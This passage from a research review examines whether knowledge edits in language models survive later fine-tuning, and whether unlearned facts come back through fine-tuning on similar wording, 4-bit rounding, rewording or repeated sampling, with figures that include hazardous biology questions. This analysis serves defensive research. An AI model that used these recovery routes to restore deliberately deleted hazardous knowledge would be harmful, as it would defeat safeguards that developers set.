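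The results for MEMIT on Llama 2 have a similar problem. The four scores for 1,000 edits are identical on zsRE and CounterFact (51.38% before fine-tuning, and 46.52%, 46.00% and 10.22% after it), although the datasets use different questions and different standards of success. The CounterFact row is probably wrong, since MEMIT scored 100% on that dataset with 100 edits and 87% with 10,000. The paper's appendix does not resolve this, and the full results are left to an online repository. None of this affects the figures for AlphaEdit on Llama 2, and many other rows support the general finding that edits fade.

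#### Why AlphaEdit's edits might fade

AlphaEdit writes its changes into directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues propose that this makes the edits vulnerable to fine-tuning, which can overwrite them without increasing its loss because those directions barely affect the model's ordinary outputs.

This explanation is incomplete, because the lack of a penalty for changing a direction does not create a reason to change it. In plain gradient descent, the change to a matrix $W$ is a sum over the training examples:

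$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i k_i^\top,$$

where $k_i$ is the vector entering the matrix, $\delta_i$ is the gradient at its output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If no $k_i$ has a component along a direction $u$, then $\Delta W u = 0$, and whatever AlphaEdit wrote along $u$ stays there. LoRA and most modern optimisers do not follow the gradient exactly, so some change can still leak into unused directions, but it would be a side effect.

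Another of the paper's experiments suggests that fine-tuning can weaken edits without overwriting them. The researchers fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that AlphaEdit had not edited, expecting this to preserve the edits. Efficacy on CounterFact still fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edits and from 100% to 60.3% with 1,000. Since the edited matrices had not changed, fine-tuning must have changed either the keys that reach them or what later layers do with their output.

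The paper also claims that fine-tuning only some layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them. That claim depends on scores of 98% and 90.55% for Llama 2 after fine-tuning all layers, which are identical to scores the paper reports elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. Its main results for Llama 2 in the same setting are between 52% and 66%. Compared with those results, fine-tuning only some layers removed no more edits.

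### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning can make a model forget all kinds of facts, so the losses above do not show that edits are especially fragile. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made the necessary comparison. They took facts that a model already knew with some confidence, edited 50 of them, and left 100 others alone. They then fine-tuned the model and tested both groups. To avoid teaching the model anything relevant, they removed training texts that shared important words with either group. These are the shares of facts that Llama 3 8B still gave after instruction tuning:

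| | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Facts from pretraining | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

MALMEN, like MEND, trains a separate network to calculate the weight change. After fine-tuning, its edited facts scored about the same as pretrained ones, but this doesn't show that they were as durable, because fine-tuning lowered the edited facts much more. They fell from 100% to 81.5%. Editing had already lowered the pretrained facts to about 80%, and fine-tuning barely lowered them further.

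How well an edit lasted also depended on the format of the later training data. Among the single-edit methods in GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits lasted worst after training on web text, film-review classification or instructions, but best after training on short factual statements like those used for the edits. MALMEN and one-layer fine-tuning, by contrast, lost the most after training on the short statements. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to the format of the editing prompt. A maintainer who tests durability with only one kind of training data could therefore choose the wrong method.

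Freezing layers helped in this study. When ROME had edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and fine-tuning changed only the layers after 40, the edited facts lasted as well as the pretrained ones. This seems to conflict with the result from Cheng and colleagues, whose edits faded even though the edited layers were frozen. One possible reason is that their fine-tuning included layers below the edited ones, which, unlike layers above, can change the key that an edit depends on. Freezing most of a model also limits what it can learn, and may be impossible once edits occupy many layers.

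#### What replaces a lost edit

When an edit fades, the model usually does not return to its original answer. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that Apple, rather than Microsoft, developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%, but after two passes of fine-tuning on web text, its most probable answers were Intel (24.7%), Nokia (14.7%) and Google (8%). Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern. They edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia rather than Paris, and fine-tuning changed the answer to London.

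Someone who wants to remove a malicious edit therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning to restore the truth, because it may replace the false answer with another false one, probably a more common name of the same kind.

These tests do not fully establish that fine-tuning erases edits, because both studies mainly used direct questions. *Knowing but Not Saying* found that models could still recall many facts that seemed lost after fine-tuning when prompted in a different format. The same could be true of some edits, although a change of format cannot explain why pretrained facts survived the same training so much better. Testing the edited facts again with worked examples in the prompt would help distinguish erased edits from those the model still stores but fails to recall.

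According to Wen and Zhang, pretrained facts last because the model learned them from many phrasings. An edit usually relies on one phrasing and a few layers. If they are right, facts implanted with SDF should last longer than those edited with ROME, since SDF teaches a fact through thousands of varied documents, but neither study included SDF. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, implanted beliefs failed to shape later reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence, because a model could keep a belief without acting on it. A direct test would implant the same facts with SDF and ROME and give both models the same further training.

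### Why deletion is the hardest case

A correction succeeds if the model gives the new answer when asked, but a deletion succeeds only if nobody can get the old answer by any means. Getting the old answer in even one context shows that the model still encodes the fact, so no finite set of tests can prove that a deletion succeeded, because the old answer might still appear in a context that the tester has not thought of.

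The threshold must also be stricter. In the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues, a fact that appears in 1% of responses would not count as encoded. But if someone draws 100 responses, the chance that at least one contains the fact is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. They would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easier for a telephone number that can be checked than for an obscure claim.

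The usual standard for deletion is a model that behaves as if its developers had retrained it without the unwanted material. Deletion should not require that the model never says the right thing, because any model can guess. Retraining a large model for each deletion is too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing one. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the material less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes it less probable, but more gently. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the hidden states for the material towards a random direction. Most methods also train the model to preserve other knowledge.

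### How deleted facts come back

#### Fine-tuning on other material

In 2024, Deeb and Roger had a model unlearn the business questions in the MMLU benchmark and found that fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning. The new training data did not contain the answers, so the model must have kept them in some form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and examines what makes such recovery possible.

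Yoon and colleagues argue that for later training to bring back deleted facts, similar wording matters more than a related topic, which earlier work had suggested was necessary. They used a model trained on facts about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn everything about ten of them, and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. One group of models then learned other facts about the same ten authors, while another learned the names of different authors through questions worded like the test questions.

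Training on similarly worded questions brought back far more of the deleted names than training on other facts about the ten authors. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, training on the other facts recovered none of the names, while training on the similarly worded questions restored names after a few updates. With another unlearning method, SCRUB, the similarly worded questions restored the names completely.

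The reason seems to be that unlearning mostly suppresses the words leading up to a fact. In the answer "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", only the name should be forgotten. But the stock phrase before it recurs in every answer, so unlearning made the phrase improbable much faster than the names. Later training on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model could then produce the names again. The unlearning had therefore caused something more like a recall failure than a missing fact.

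#### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values, so rounding may erase a small change. In *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026), unlearning BBC news articles changed the weights of a Llama 2 7B model by an average of 0.00003. The gap between neighbouring values at 4 bits was 0.268, about 9,000 times as large. By this calculation, at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

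The model's behaviour changed accordingly:

| Model | Verbatim recall of deleted articles | Knowledge of deleted articles | Knowledge of other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2 | 64.4 | 53.9 |
| Original, 4-bit | 36.2 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| Unlearned | 0 | 24.3 | 0.7 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 24.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

The scores measure overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. Rounding brought back most of the deleted knowledge. It also brought back knowledge about the other articles, which the model should have kept but had almost entirely lost during unlearning.

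The two 4-bit models still differ in verbatim recall, at 36.2 and 24.4, so rounding cannot have made them identical. Mishra and Mehreen calculated the gap from the full range of the weights, but practical rounding methods often use finer steps for small groups of weights. That is probably why some of the unlearning survived. Rounding could also erase a useful edit that is spread thinly over many weights, so a maintainer should test edits on the compressed model that people will use.

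#### Rewording and repeated sampling

Unlearned facts can sometimes be recovered without changing the model. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) reworded questions to emphasise their most important words and kept greedy decoding. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51.2% of the supposedly forgotten answers about news articles, 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books, and 54.4% of those to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Sampling several answers to the original wording recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3% respectively.

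These figures show how much knowledge can still be recovered after unlearning, but they overstate how easily an outsider could recover it. The researchers used the model as it was before unlearning to decide which words mattered. They also tried several versions of a question, and with only four options, some versions will get the right answer by luck. Asking the same questions of a model that had never seen the material would show how many of the recoveries were guesses.

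*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from largely the same group, compared three ways to recover forgotten information from newer models. The table gives the share of forgotten answers to direct questions that came back.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B: sampling | Llama 3.1 8B: rounding | Llama 3.1 8B: rewording | Qwen3 32B: sampling | Qwen3 32B: rounding | Qwen3 32B: rewording |
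|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 85.7% | 51.9% | 82.6% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| NPO | 49.2% | 82.3% | 30.9% | 39.0% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Task vector | 32.6% | 39.0% | 12.9% | 32.5% | 56.8% | 29.9% |
| RMU | 73.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 33.7% | 17.9% | 28.9% |
| Attention shifting | 78.1% | 55.9% | 78.9% | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 30.3% | 0% | 18.5% |

Testing only one way of recovering answers could be badly misleading. With attention shifting, neither rounding nor rewording recovered any answers from Qwen3 32B, but sampling recovered nine-tenths of them.

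Across the three models in the study, indirect questions recovered deleted facts more often than direct questions in 40 of 54 comparisons. For example, a model may no longer name someone's country of citizenship but still name the continent. Edits have the opposite problem, since models often fail to use a new fact when a question takes several steps to answer. In both cases, the direct answer changes more than the knowledge connected to it.

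### Methods reported to resist recovery

PALU flattens the model's predictions at the start of an unwanted answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, almost none of the forgotten facts seem to be recoverable, but PALU halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks. Qian and colleagues report that it made the model forget 93% of the target knowledge, but their results by question type show a reduction of only 21% on direct questions. The model may therefore have forgotten few facts, and the recovery rate counts only those.

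This is one form of a wider trade-off. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger unlearning makes facts harder to recover but eventually leaves the model producing nonsense. They attribute the collapse to training that penalises every word in the unwanted text, including common words such as "when" and "did". In Mishra and Mehreen's tests, forgetting produced by plain gradient ascent did survive rounding, but the model also lost all measured knowledge of the other articles. Their remedy adds a penalty meant to force larger changes. They say in the abstract that it preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but in the detailed news results the best verbatim score was 24.2 with the remedy and 24.4 without it.

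Varying the wording has produced better results. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions about the ten authors before unlearning them, so that the model could not satisfy the training by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, later training on similarly worded questions no longer brought back any names, and the model kept more of its knowledge about other authors. Models recall facts more easily when they first learn them in varied wording, so deleting facts properly plausibly needs variety too. However, the main tests used invented facts added by fine-tuning, and models may be able to recall facts from pretraining in more ways.

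*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the hidden states for unwanted material away from their original positions and limits the weight changes to directions that matter little for other knowledge. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity fell from 48.8% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.3% to 60.6%. In separate tests on books and news articles, the method reportedly resisted rewording, rounding to 4 or 8 bits, and attempts to detect whether a text had been in the training data.

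These three robustness tests of KUDA did not include recovery through fine-tuning. This omission matters because AlphaEdit restricts its changes in a similar way, and its edits faded under fine-tuning. The evidence for Yoon and colleagues' method is strongest on resistance to fine-tuning. Applying their method and KUDA to the same model and testing every recovery route would be more informative than another test of either alone.

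### How elicitation compares

Asking a model to think first, or giving it worked examples, doesn't change the weights, so there is no edit that could fade, but someone has to do it again for every question. The knowledge these prompts draw on also seems fairly durable, since fine-tuning had little effect on pretrained facts in Wen and Zhang's study. In-context editing doesn't change the weights either, and a maintainer can keep the stored text when replacing the model.

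Elicitation methods that involve training are less secure. Reinforcement learning for better recall changes the weights, so later training could weaken its effect just as it weakens an edit. Probes and steering don't change the weights, but they depend on the hidden states of one model. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed those states much more than editing did, in every layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. A probe trained before fine-tuning may therefore be inaccurate on the same model afterwards.

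Switching to a new model is a larger problem. *Inside-Out* showed that even the amount of hidden knowledge varies widely between models. Anyone who relies on a trained probe or steering direction needs to retest it on the same set of questions with known answers whenever the model changes.
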